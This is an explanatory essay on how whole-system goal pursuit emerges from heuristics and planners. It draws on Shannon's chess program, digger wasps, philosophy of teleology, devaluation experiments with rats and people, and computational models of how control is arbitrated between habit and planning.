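# How whole-system goal pursuit arises from heuristics and planners

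## Goals of a whole system and goals of its parts

Goal pursuit is behaviour that keeps bringing about a particular outcome, such as a won game or a warm room. In animals, people and machines, it usually comes from a mixture of components. Some are heuristics, rules that map a kind of situation to a response without working out the consequences. Others are planners, which predict the results of possible actions and use those predictions to choose between them. The whole system can appear to pursue a goal that no single component contains. A chess program is one of the simplest examples, because anyone can inspect all its parts.

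### A chess program and a digger wasp

A main part of the chess program described in Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) is a formula that scores any position. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and the program subtracts the opponent's total from its own. It deducts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon took these rules from the experience of many players and warned that they are valid only statistically.

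The program also searches ahead. It lists its legal moves, lists the opponent's replies to each, scores the resulting positions and assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. A deeper search repeats the procedure for more moves on each side.

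Only one term in Shannon's formula, the value of the king, concerns winning. He set it at 200, more than all the other terms could add up to, as an artificial way of including checkmate. Both sides have a king in any ordinary position, so the two values cancel out until checkmate is close enough for the search to find. For most of the game, the program gathers material and mobility, which tend to lead to wins.

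Shannon also played against a program that had neither search nor evaluation and picked legal moves at random. He could usually checkmate it within four or five moves. Search and evaluation are also weak without each other. A score taken in the middle of a queen exchange, just before Black recaptures, puts White a queen ahead. A search without a score has to run to the end of the game, which takes far too long. Strong engines now score positions with trained neural networks, but *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026), a teaching paper, still describes engine design as Shannon did, in terms of search and evaluation.

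The digger wasp *Sphex* is known for behaviour that looks purposeful but supposedly is not. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes inside as if to inspect it, then comes out and drags the cricket in. According to the story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again, and will do this forty times in a row. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

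Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence was mixed from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also visited another colony of the same species, where wasps began to drag the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a related wasp do the same on the fifth trial. The most systematic test that Keijzer found is a 1985 study by Jane Brockmann, who moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

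Brockmann considered the repetition useful, since prey can get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. When she finally left the prey where the wasp had put it, the wasp always drew it in. A rule such as "if the prey has moved, fetch it and start again" will therefore stock the burrow in most natural circumstances, and fails mainly when an experimenter keeps moving the prey. This makes the repetition poor evidence that the routine serves no goal. Some wasps did break the loop, but they need not have planned anything, because a second rule could have taken over.

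### Basic vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary for describing such mixtures comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from rewards. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The table explains the main terms, and three terms for components, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a four-room flat.

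| Term | Meaning | In the robot cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation at a given moment | The room it is in, which rooms are dirty, how much charge is left |
| Action | Something the system can do in that state | Clean the room, move next door, return to the charger |
| Reward | A number that marks how good the immediate result is | +1 for each room cleaned, −10 if the battery runs out away from the charger |
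| Policy | The rule, learned or designed, that gives an action for each situation | The complete set of instructions for what to do next |
| Value function | An estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a state or an action | About 4 with a full battery and four dirty rooms, close to −10 with an almost empty battery far from the charger |
| Heuristic | A rule that maps a kind of situation to a response without working out the consequences | "Below 20% charge, go to the charger" |
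| Planner | A component that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses by those predictions | A route finder that calculates how many rooms the remaining charge will cover |
| Local optimizer | A component that improves some measure of its own, which may differ from what the whole achieves | A motor controller that adjusts suction to collect as much dust per minute as possible |

Reward and value can differ greatly. A cleaning robot gets no reward for returning to its charger, but returning has a high value when the battery is low because it makes later cleaning possible.

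The motor controller does its own job best at full suction. This drains the battery, so the robot may stop with two rooms still dirty. If the robot also has the 20% rule, it recharges and carries on, so the same controller does little harm. An engineer who examined only the controller could not tell whether the flat would end up clean.

The terms also fit Shannon's program. Its scoring formula is a heuristic that gives each position a number, which serves as a rough value function. The search is a planner, and it is also a local optimizer because it maximises the score, and a high score doesn't guarantee a win.

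### Three meanings of having a goal

Saying that a system has a goal can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence. The most permissive meaning is that attributing the goal to the system helps an observer predict its behaviour. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. The opponent could trace the machine's physical state (the physical stance), follow its program's instructions (the design stance), or work out the most rational move given the rules and goals of chess (the intentional stance). The intentional stance treats the machine as an agent with beliefs and desires. By 1971, the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than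 being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

One objection is that everything passes the test. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett answers that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict its behavior, because we already knew it would stay put. A harder objection is that usefulness depends on the observer. Beings who could calculate the motion of every particle would not need to attribute goals to people to predict their behavior. Dennett replies that these beings would still miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements and sounds that all have the same effect on the market, but a particle-level description does not group them together.

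Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes making this kind of grouping a formal requirement, which he calls the unity condition. Under this condition, we can attribute a goal only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, the chemical explains the behaviour and the goal of eating adds nothing. But if the animal obtains food in many ways, in response to many different signs, getting food may be the only thing the episodes share. The restriction seems useful because it excludes very simple systems for a reason that does not depend on how clever the observer is.

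In the second meaning, a system has a goal if it reaches the same result despite varied obstacles. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, adopt two criteria from earlier philosophers: persistence, the ability to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, the ability to reach the goal from different starting points. A bacterium swimming towards food has both, while a ball blown off course by the wind does not return to its path. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had explained this kind of behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from the goal to correct its movement. Their example of a purposeful machine was a target-seeking torpedo. A clock does not qualify, although people build it for a purpose, because its movement leads to no specific final condition.

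In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also require that a system start an action in relation to the goal and end it in a meaningful way, for example by registering success or by giving up coherently. A system-level goal can be defined without these added requirements, as an outcome that the whole system reliably brings about even when conditions change, whether or not any part represents it.

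In the third and most demanding sense, the system represents the goal and uses that representation to choose what to do. McShea and Babcock give the example of a person who pictures a yard free of pinecones, stops for a snack and a text message, and eventually goes out to clear it. Feedback alone does not require such a representation. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast an amoeba, which simply follows a source, with a cat that runs towards where a mouse will be.

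A thermostat shows how the three meanings differ. It has a goal in the sense of reliable outcomes, because it keeps a room near 20 degrees on mild and cold days, with the door open or shut, if the boiler is strong enough. The case that it has a goal in the predictive sense is much weaker. Saying that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees is accurate, but it doesn't help an engineer who understands the mechanism. Dennett accepts the thermostat only as an extremely degenerate case, and Bennett's unity condition excludes it because a single stimulus can explain everything it does.

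The thermostat's dial setting is a physical stand-in for the target, and the thermostat uses it to switch the boiler on and off. The thermostat is not a planner, because it does not predict what the boiler will do or compare alternatives. It is also unclear what the setting represents, since, as Dennett points out, the same mechanism with different connections could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, the room goes cold while the thermostat works exactly as before. This happens because the thermostat maintains the temperature at the sensor, which matches the temperature of the room only under normal conditions.

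### Coherence and competence

Unlike the thermostat, a beginner at chess has a goal in mind, checkmate, and chooses moves for its sake, but rarely achieves it. The beginner lacks competence, which is the ability to bring an outcome about. Competence can vary separately from coherence, which is the degree to which choices at different times and in different situations fit one goal or one set of preferences. Shannon notes that reducing the depth of the search makes his chess program a weaker player. This reduction doesn't change the program's aim.

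The parts of a system also often perform their own tasks well without sharing a goal. For example, a house may have a good thermostat and a good automatic window opener that keeps the air fresh. On a winter day, the opener lets heat out and the thermostat makes the heater burn more fuel to replace it.

It can be difficult to tell from behaviour whether a system lacks a goal or the ability to pursue it well. Shannon prints a game in which White moves two pawns and exposes the king to checkmate on Black's second move. From this game alone, White could be a very bad player who wants to win or a player who wants to lose. More games would help, since a player who wants to lose should also find ways to lose in positions where a careless player survives. The same difficulty arises with the intentional stance. Someone using it predicts the most rational move, so a failed prediction may mean that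 the system has another goal or that it pursues the assumed one badly. Dennett acknowledges that such predictions are vulnerable to flaws in a system's design. The problem also affects formal measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of an outcome explains behaviour.

### Why systems mix rules with planning

In his classic account of "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and organisations fall short of perfect rationality because their time, memory and knowledge are limited. They cannot compare every option, so they use shortcuts and often stop at one that is good enough, which Simon called "satisficing".

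Chess shows how severe the limits are. Shannon considered two machines that would play perfectly. The first, a pure planner, would follow every line of play to the end of the game. There are about 10¹²⁰ such lines from the opening position, so at a million lines per second the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The second would rely only on stored responses, looking up the correct move in a dictionary of all possible positions. That dictionary would have roughly 10⁴³ entries, too many to store.

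Shannon estimated that searching even three moves for each side would take more than 16 minutes per move, at a computing speed he considered very optimistic. He therefore proposed one rule for selecting the moves worth examining, with priority for checks, captures and attacks, and another for determining when a position was calm enough to score. The machine could also play its first moves from a memory of standard openings. Human experts are even more selective. Shannon reports an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Outside chess, animals and people also divide control between habit and planning.

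These shortcuts can make the program lose even when every component works as designed. A rule that selects promising moves may discard a strong move that looks bad at first, such as a sacrifice. A search of limited depth can miss a checkmate one move beyond its limit.

In Shannon's program, one routine makes every choice outside the memorised openings. It compares all the options on the same scale, so the rules and the search work towards the same end. But in an animal, a person or a trained network, several components may influence the next action, and they may have learned from different experiences or favour different outcomes. The question is when such a mixture acts as if it had one goal.

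## Habits and plans in animals and people

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food appears to be pursuing the food. It may be using a planner, which predicts that pressing will bring a pellet the rat wants. It may instead be following a heuristic, or habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the movement automatically after many rewards. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the food stays good and the lever keeps delivering it, so watching the rat for longer will not tell them apart. An experimenter has to change something that only a planner would take into account.

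### The devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. They did this by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

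The last step has to take place without food. If pressing still delivered the spoiled pellets, the rats could learn from them that pressing now led to bad food, and even a pure habit would fade. Without pellets, a difference between the groups can only come from what the rats already knew about the lever and the food.

In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Illness alone cannot explain this, because the controls had been ill too, and a further test confirmed that they had about as strong an aversion to a different food. The rats must have known which food the lever produced and pressed less because they now disliked it. Psychologists call a response that passes this test goal-directed and usually treat one that fails it as a habit.

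Rats do not always stop working for a food after it has been devalued. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an earlier study by Adams in which rats with five days of training pressed the lever for the devalued food as much as controls did. They pressed less once the lever delivered food again, so they had acquired the aversion but had failed to use it. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), Adams found in 1982 that moderately trained rats held back from pressing after devaluation, while extensively trained rats kept pressing.

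*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots data from a similar experiment, which compared rats that had earned 120 rewards with rats that had earned 360. Early in the test, devaluation affected the two groups differently. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, also says that about 360 rewards are enough to create a habit when rats can press freely throughout a session.

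The number of rewards an animal has received only roughly predicts whether its behavior has become a habit. Dickinson argued that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A rat that is still learning presses a lever quickly at some times and slowly at others, and the amount of food it gets varies accordingly. Once it presses at a steady rate, it has little variation from which to learn that connection.

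Bouton's laboratory found that rats could earn roughly 1,054 rewards over 66 sessions without forming a habit. Pressing produced rewards only while a 30-second tone sounded, and about half the tones ended without one. When every tone brought at least one reward, rats did form a habit, even though they earned the same number of rewards as a comparison group that stayed goal-directed. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to a behaviour once its result becomes predictable.

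Control does not always shift steadily from planning to habit. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained separate groups of rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. Two days was hardly enough time to form a habit through long repetition, so the rats in that group may instead not yet have learned which action produced which food.

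### Evidence from the brain

If separate mechanisms control goal-directed actions and habits, researchers should be able to damage one and spare the other. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reviews experiments in rats that come close to this. Lesions of the prelimbic cortex, the dorsomedial striatum or the mediodorsal thalamus make rats less sensitive to devaluation. Damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum has the opposite effect, so even extensively trained rats stop working for food they no longer want.

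A rat may fail the devaluation test after a lesion for reasons other than habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that it might be confused or forgetful, or unable to combine its knowledge of the lever with its dislike of the food. A faulty planner would then still be controlling its behavior. General confusion is unlikely to explain the results of the dorsolateral lesions, since the damaged rats pass a test that intact rats fail. But these results do not prove that the two mechanisms compete directly, because habits are fast and removing them may only give a slower process time to act.

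Another experiment shows why it is risky to infer from the brain area involved whether a behaviour is planned or habitual. Bouton and colleagues trained rats extensively on one response and moderately on another. Devaluing the reward reduced both responses, so both were goal-directed. Yet temporarily inactivating the prelimbic cortex suppressed only the moderately trained response, and inactivating the nearby infralimbic cortex suppressed only the extensively trained one. These different effects therefore did not reflect a division between planning and habit. The infralimbic cortex seems to matter for well-practised behaviour, whether or not that behaviour has become a habit.

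### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning gives an exact version of the distinction. Model-free learning keeps one number for each action and adjusts it after each result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward that followed it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves towards the latest reward. The rule does not record what the reward was or why it came.

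Model-based control uses a model of the environment to calculate an action's value at the moment of choice. It multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by that outcome's current worth, then adds up the results.

Suppose a lever has delivered food worth 10 for so long that its stored value is 10, while a chain delivers a different food worth 4. The lever's food then becomes worthless. A planner with this information computes 0 for the lever and 4 for the chain, so it pulls the chain on the next trial. A model-free learner with α = 0.1 still has stored values of 10 for the lever and 4 for the chain, so it keeps pressing the lever. Each press lowers the lever's stored value by 10%, first to 9, then to 8.1, and so on. The learner switches to the chain after the ninth press, when the lever's value falls to 3.9.

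A higher learning rate would shorten the delay; with α = 0.5, two presses would be enough. But suppose the lever's food is still good and a random half of presses give a reward of 20 while the rest give nothing, so the average is still 10. Starting from a stored value of 10, the fast learner would abandon this better option after two empty presses in a row, which happens a quarter of the time. The slow learner would need nine in a row, which happens about once in 500 times. A low learning rate makes a habit slow to adjust after a change, but it also makes the habit less sensitive to chance while conditions stay the same.

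The formula also explains why the start of the devaluation test is informative. None of the rats receive food, so r is 0 in both groups, and purely model-free learning would lower the stored value at the same rate in each. All the rats eventually press less, but a difference in the first few presses requires a controller that links the lever to a particular food and that food to its current value.

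The planner also depends on learning, because it needs an up-to-date value for the outcome. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier work in which a single bout of illness after drinking sucrose reduced rats' lever pressing only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. In their 2005 experiments, they trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Illness right after the sucrose session reduced the second action, but the first declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again. Robert Rescorla did find an effect on lever and chain responses without a second tasting, so the requirement is not universal. Still, a rat may sometimes keep responding because its planner is using an old value for the food, which would look like a habit in the test.

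### The two-step task

Much of the evidence that people mix model-free and model-based control comes from a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes it. On each trial, a participant chooses between two symbols, which we can call left and right. Left leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and to a green screen 30% of the time. Right has the opposite probabilities. The participant then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant has to keep learning.

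The two strategies lead to different choices after a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses left, unexpectedly lands on the green screen, and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of left, because left came before the win, and tends to choose it again. A planner raises the value of the green screen and switches to right, because right usually leads there. After a common transition, both strategies favour repeating a choice that led to a win.

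People show both patterns. A win makes them more likely to repeat their first choice whatever the transition, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect also depends on whether the transition was common or rare, as planning predicts. The standard analysis describes the mixture with a weight w:

Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

A pure planner has w = 1 and a purely model-free learner has w = 0. An intermediate weight could mean either that a person blends two values in every choice or that they alternate between strategies. The two controllers in the analysis also partly overlap. The model-based controller computes which screen each symbol will probably lead to, but takes the values of the choices on that screen from the same trial-and-error learning that the model-free controller uses.

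Kool and colleagues found that planning earns almost no extra money in this task. They simulated players with eleven different weights on a thousand sets of drifting rewards, and the weight made practically no difference to the winnings. This is partly because, when the best choice on the blue screen is better than the best choice on the green screen, choosing left gains only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the difference. Since the chances of winning stay between 25% and 75%, a perfectly informed planner could improve its chances by 20 percentage points at most, and usually by much less. A mixed result on this task is therefore weak evidence that people cannot plan. In a redesigned task where planning did increase winnings, participants planned more without anyone telling them to.

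The scores also depend on whether participants understand the task as the experimenter does. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued that people can appear model-free when they are planning with a mistaken model, and that clearer instructions make behaviour look much more model-based. For example, a participant who believes that the left symbol itself brings luck on the next screen will choose left again after any win, even one that followed a rare transition, and the analysis will count that choice as model-free. Balleine and Dezfouli similarly note that it is hard to know how accurately participants track the transitions or which features of the task they use.

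People with high model-free scores don't seem to do badly on devaluation tests, as they should if the score measured habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies that compared the measures directly. In both, people with higher model-based scores adapted better to devaluation, but model-free scores were unrelated to performance. These results support the link between model-based control and goal-directed action, but leave the link between model-free learning and habit in doubt.

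### Attempts to create habits in people

An early attempt to repeat the rat habit experiments with people seemed to work. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People trained for three days reduced their key presses for that snack less than people trained for one day.

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce a habit by extending training, and failed each time. The table gives the amounts of training they compared.

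| Experiment | What participants did | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | Pressed keys to win pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| 3A and 3B | Pressed keys to earn snacks, as in the 2009 study | 1 or 3 days |

In Experiment 1A, the researchers devalued one of the shocks by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. Participants then responded 74% less on average to the signal for that shock, but only 2% less to the signal for the other. More training made no reliable difference. In Experiment 3B, people in the three-day group had pressed the keys more than 11,000 times on average, compared with about 2,100 times in the one-day group, but both groups adapted equally well when they were full.

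In *Determining the effects of training duration*, Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated the 2009 design in four laboratories, with more than 300 participants and a preregistered plan. They found no overall effect of training either. In an exploratory analysis, people with little stress appeared to become more habitual with training, while highly stressed people were habitual from the start, but this pattern needs a separate test.

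These failures do not show that people lack habits. In each of de Wit's experiments, some participants kept responding for devalued outcomes. Others may have formed a habit but overridden it, particularly when told explicitly what had changed. Bouton suggests that something in the procedures may have turned the habits back into goal-directed actions. The training may also have been too short. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues mention, people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254.

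In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained outside the laboratory on a smartphone game, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the players who engaged most with the game, and so had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning with goal-directed behaviour, the reverse of what the usual theory predicts. The main alternative to the devaluation test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, also failed to reveal habits in people in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025).

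### Habits that store no values

The poor match between model-free scores and habits may arise because habits do not consist of stored values, as Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019. In their account, an action becomes habitual because the animal repeats it in a certain situation, whether or not a reward follows. One could write this rule as H ← H + α(a − H), where H is the strength of the habit and a is 1 if the animal performs the action and 0 if it does something else.

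In the lever example, a model-free learner eventually corrects itself, because each worthless press lowers the stored value of pressing. A habit built by repetition instead gets stronger with each press, even if the food is worthless, and weakens only if something else makes the animal pull the chain. Such a habit contains no information about the goal, so if it serves one, that is because a process that responds to outcomes chose the action often enough for the habit to form.

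Repetition alone cannot easily explain why Bouton's rats formed a habit when every tone brought a reward but not when only half did. A supporter of the repetition theory could reply that a habit also formed in the second case, but the unpredictable rewards kept the planner in control. The devaluation test cannot settle this because it shows only whether the habit or the planner has more influence on behavior.

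### Dual-process theories of reasoning

Psychologists who study reasoning draw a similar distinction between two types of thinking. In the version that Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defend, Type 1 processes run automatically once something triggers them, while Type 2 processes need working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind. In a familiar example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but working through the sum gives 5 cents.

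Type 2 thinking includes planning but is broader, since a person can check a sum without choosing between actions. Type 1 thinking also includes more than habits, such as recognising a face. Even so, some findings about habits and plans fit the theory well. Gershman and colleagues report that people who must keep other information in mind make choices that look more model-free, and that model-based choices take longer.

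David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in 2018 that the features attributed to the two types do not go together. Popular accounts describe one type as unconscious, unintentional, effortless and uncontrollable, and the other as the opposite. But a skilled typist starts typing intentionally, can stop at will, and gives almost no thought to the individual keys. Four features that can each be present or absent allow sixteen combinations, so a theory of two types has to explain why mainly two would occur.

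Evidence on habits supports the objection. In de Wit's Experiment 3B, people with three days of training were more likely than those with one day to report that they pressed without having to consciously remember to, yet they adapted to devaluation just as well. Similarly, in the infralimbic cortex result in rats, extensively trained behaviour was still goal-directed.

Evans and Stanovich can answer that only the use of working memory defines the types, and that speed or lack of awareness is merely typical. This makes the theory easier to defend but less informative, because an observer who knew that a process was fast or automatic would no longer know whether it takes account of consequences.

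### Habits when conditions change

The evidence still supports a modest distinction between habits and plans. An action can depend on the current value of its outcome or persist regardless of it, and experimenters can shift rats toward either pattern through training or brain damage. The evidence is much weaker for two fully separate systems, each with its own speed, brain area and level of awareness.

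The two kinds of control can contribute to the same action. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that learned two actions in strict alternation, each for a different food. After the rats had stopped performing both actions, the experimenters gave them one of the foods for free. The rats resumed the action that had usually followed that food, rather than the action that had earned it, so the food worked as a trigger. Spoiling the trigger food did not change this. In related experiments, spoiling the food that the revived action earned made the rats perform that action less vigorously. A learned association selected the action, and the value of its outcome influenced whether the rat carried it out.

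Gershman and colleagues explain that a habit can serve a goal well because model-free learning takes very little computation and, with enough experience, leads to the behaviour that brings the most reward, as long as the relevant conditions stay the same. A rat with a firm lever habit stays as well fed as a rat that plans every press. The digger wasp's routine likewise stocked the burrow unless an experimenter kept moving the cricket.

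Whether an animal still reaches its goal after a change depends on what else can take over from the habit. Overtrained rats quickly stop pressing the lever once it actually delivers the spoiled food. Damage to the brain areas that support goal-directed action weakens this adjustment, which suggests that the habit does not adjust on its own.

Bouton's experiments show that goal-directed control can also return before any such feedback. His laboratory trained rats to press a lever, a little in one box and then extensively in another, until pressing became a habit there. After devaluation, the rats kept pressing in the second box but held back in the first. Rats in a similar experiment also held back in a third box, where they had never pressed a lever. An unexpected meal of a different food just before the test also made rats with the habit sensitive to devaluation again. The habit had suppressed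 what the rats knew about the lever and its food, but they had not lost that knowledge.

Habits therefore cause the most trouble when the outcome has changed but the surroundings look the same. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, the strength of that habit did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate.

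## How a system decides whether to plan or to act from habit

People who eat stale popcorn at the cinema know how it tastes. Whether this knowledge affects what they do depends on arbitration, the process that determines whether a planner or a habit system controls the next action. Arbitration takes information about these two controllers, such as how accurate or slow each one is, and applies a rule that either selects one or combines them.

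### Choosing the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain relies on either a planner or a model-free learner, depending on which is less uncertain. In their model, both estimate the value of each action and track the variance of that estimate, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true value. For each action, the system uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if the other estimate is higher. It then picks an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be picked.

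Uncertainty in this sense is different from chance. Once a controller has established that a lever pays off on half of all presses, the lever's value is no longer uncertain, even though the outcome of each press is still random.

The planner is more certain early in training because it learns more from each experience. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then go to a food tray. When the rat finds its first pellet, the planner can combine this with what it has learned about the lever and raise the value of pressing at once. The model-free learner at first raises only the value of going to the tray. It raises the value of pressing later, when the rat presses again and reaches a situation that now has a higher stored value.

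With practice the stored values become more accurate, but the planner still makes errors because a search through possible futures has many branches and a brain has to skip some of them. Daw and colleagues model these errors as noise that grows with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value adds no such noise, so in their simulations the model-free learner eventually became more certain than the planner about the lever, and devaluation no longer affected pressing.

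The model also predicts exceptions. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so the search is short and the planner stays in control. The planner also stays in control when two actions lead to two different foods, because the animal then has less recent experience of each action. Experiments with rats show both patterns, though the evidence about the tray is thin. In the experiment the model draws on, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

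A controller's estimate can have low variance and still be wrong. Suppose the stored value of pressing is 0.9 with a variance of 0.005, and the rat then falls ill after eating the food somewhere else. The planner now computes a value of 0 with a variance of 0.01. The illness hasn't changed the stored value or its variance, which is still the lower of the two, so the rule picks 0.9 and the rat keeps pressing.

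### Weighing better information against lost time

In this model, both controllers evaluate every action before the arbitrator compares them, so acting from habit saves no time. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) treats this as a serious flaw, because practice makes responses faster. For example, rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look from one arm to the other, but they do so much less after long training.

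Their alternative runs the planner only when thinking is worth the time. For each action, the system plans if

VPI > R × τ

Here R is the average reward per second, τ is the time that planning takes, and VPI is the value of perfect information, the expected gain from learning the action's true value. This information is useful only if it changes the choice, which happens when an action that looked inferior turns out to be the best, or when the apparent best turns out to be worse than the runner-up.

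Suppose habit values action A at 5 and action B at 4.5. Planning would reveal B to be worth 7 with probability 0.2 and 3.875 otherwise, which averages 4.5. Without planning, the system picks A. If B turns out to be worth 7, the system switches and gains 2, and if B is worth 3.875, it stays with A and gains nothing:

VPI = 0.2 × (7 − 5) + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4

At an average reward of 0.1 per second, planning is worthwhile as long as it takes less than four seconds. If the animal's surroundings provide reward at twice that rate, the limit drops to two seconds.

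Uncertainty alone does not justify planning under this rule. If B could be worth either 4.1 or 4.9, A would be better in both cases, so learning B's exact value would be worth nothing. Daw and colleagues' rule does not compare the actions in this way, so the two models make different predictions about animals that can choose between two levers. The table shows which kind of control each theory predicts after long training, and includes Dickinson's theory that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a connection between its responses and its rewards.

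| Choice | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either | Planning |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning | Planning |
| Two levers, foods of clearly different value | Habit | Planning | Habit |

Experiments had confirmed the predictions in the first and third rows, on which all three theories agree. Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of the predictions in the other two rows.

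In a simulated devaluation test, agents with 40 training trials were still planning and reacted to devaluation immediately. Agents with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and they kept pressing because the devaluation itself had no effect on the switch to planning. But the test delivered no food, so their average reward fell, and taking time to plan meant giving up less. The stored values of their options also moved closer together, which made information more valuable. These two changes eventually led the agents to resume planning and adapt.

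The rule calculates the value of information entirely from the habit system's estimates, so a spoken warning could change what a person's planner predicts without making the person any more likely to plan. The rule also assumes that planning always finds the true values, so it can favor long deliberation even for a beginner who knows too little to benefit from it.

Daw and colleagues take the planner's uncertainty into account, and they use it to explain why rats sometimes have to taste a devalued food again before they stop working for it. They propose that tasting reduces this uncertainty, which gives the planner control. Keramati and colleagues instead propose that the planner was already in control and only lacked the food's new value. If Daw and colleagues are right, rats with a disabled habit system should not need the extra taste.

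### When planning earns more reward

An arbitrator could also compare how much reward each controller brings. In the original two-step task, this comparison would give planning no advantage, because simulations by Kool and colleagues showed that planners earn practically nothing extra. To increase the reward from planning, they widened the range of the chances of winning, made those chances change faster, and let each first choice lead reliably to one screen. They also removed the second choice and replaced wins and losses with points that showed exactly what an option was currently worth. Each change alone made little difference, but all five together strengthened the relationship between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

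In the version for human players, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. One ship in each pair always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet's reward ranges from −4 to 5 points and changes over time. A planner that has just found the red planet rewarding can use this knowledge with either pair. A model-free learner stores a separate value for each ship, so a good trip with one pair does not affect its choice with the other.

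Kool and colleagues analysed 381 people, each of whom played one of the two tasks:

| | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight on planning (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between planning and reward | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Predicted reward per trial without planning | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted reward per trial with pure planning | about 0.52 | 1.25 |

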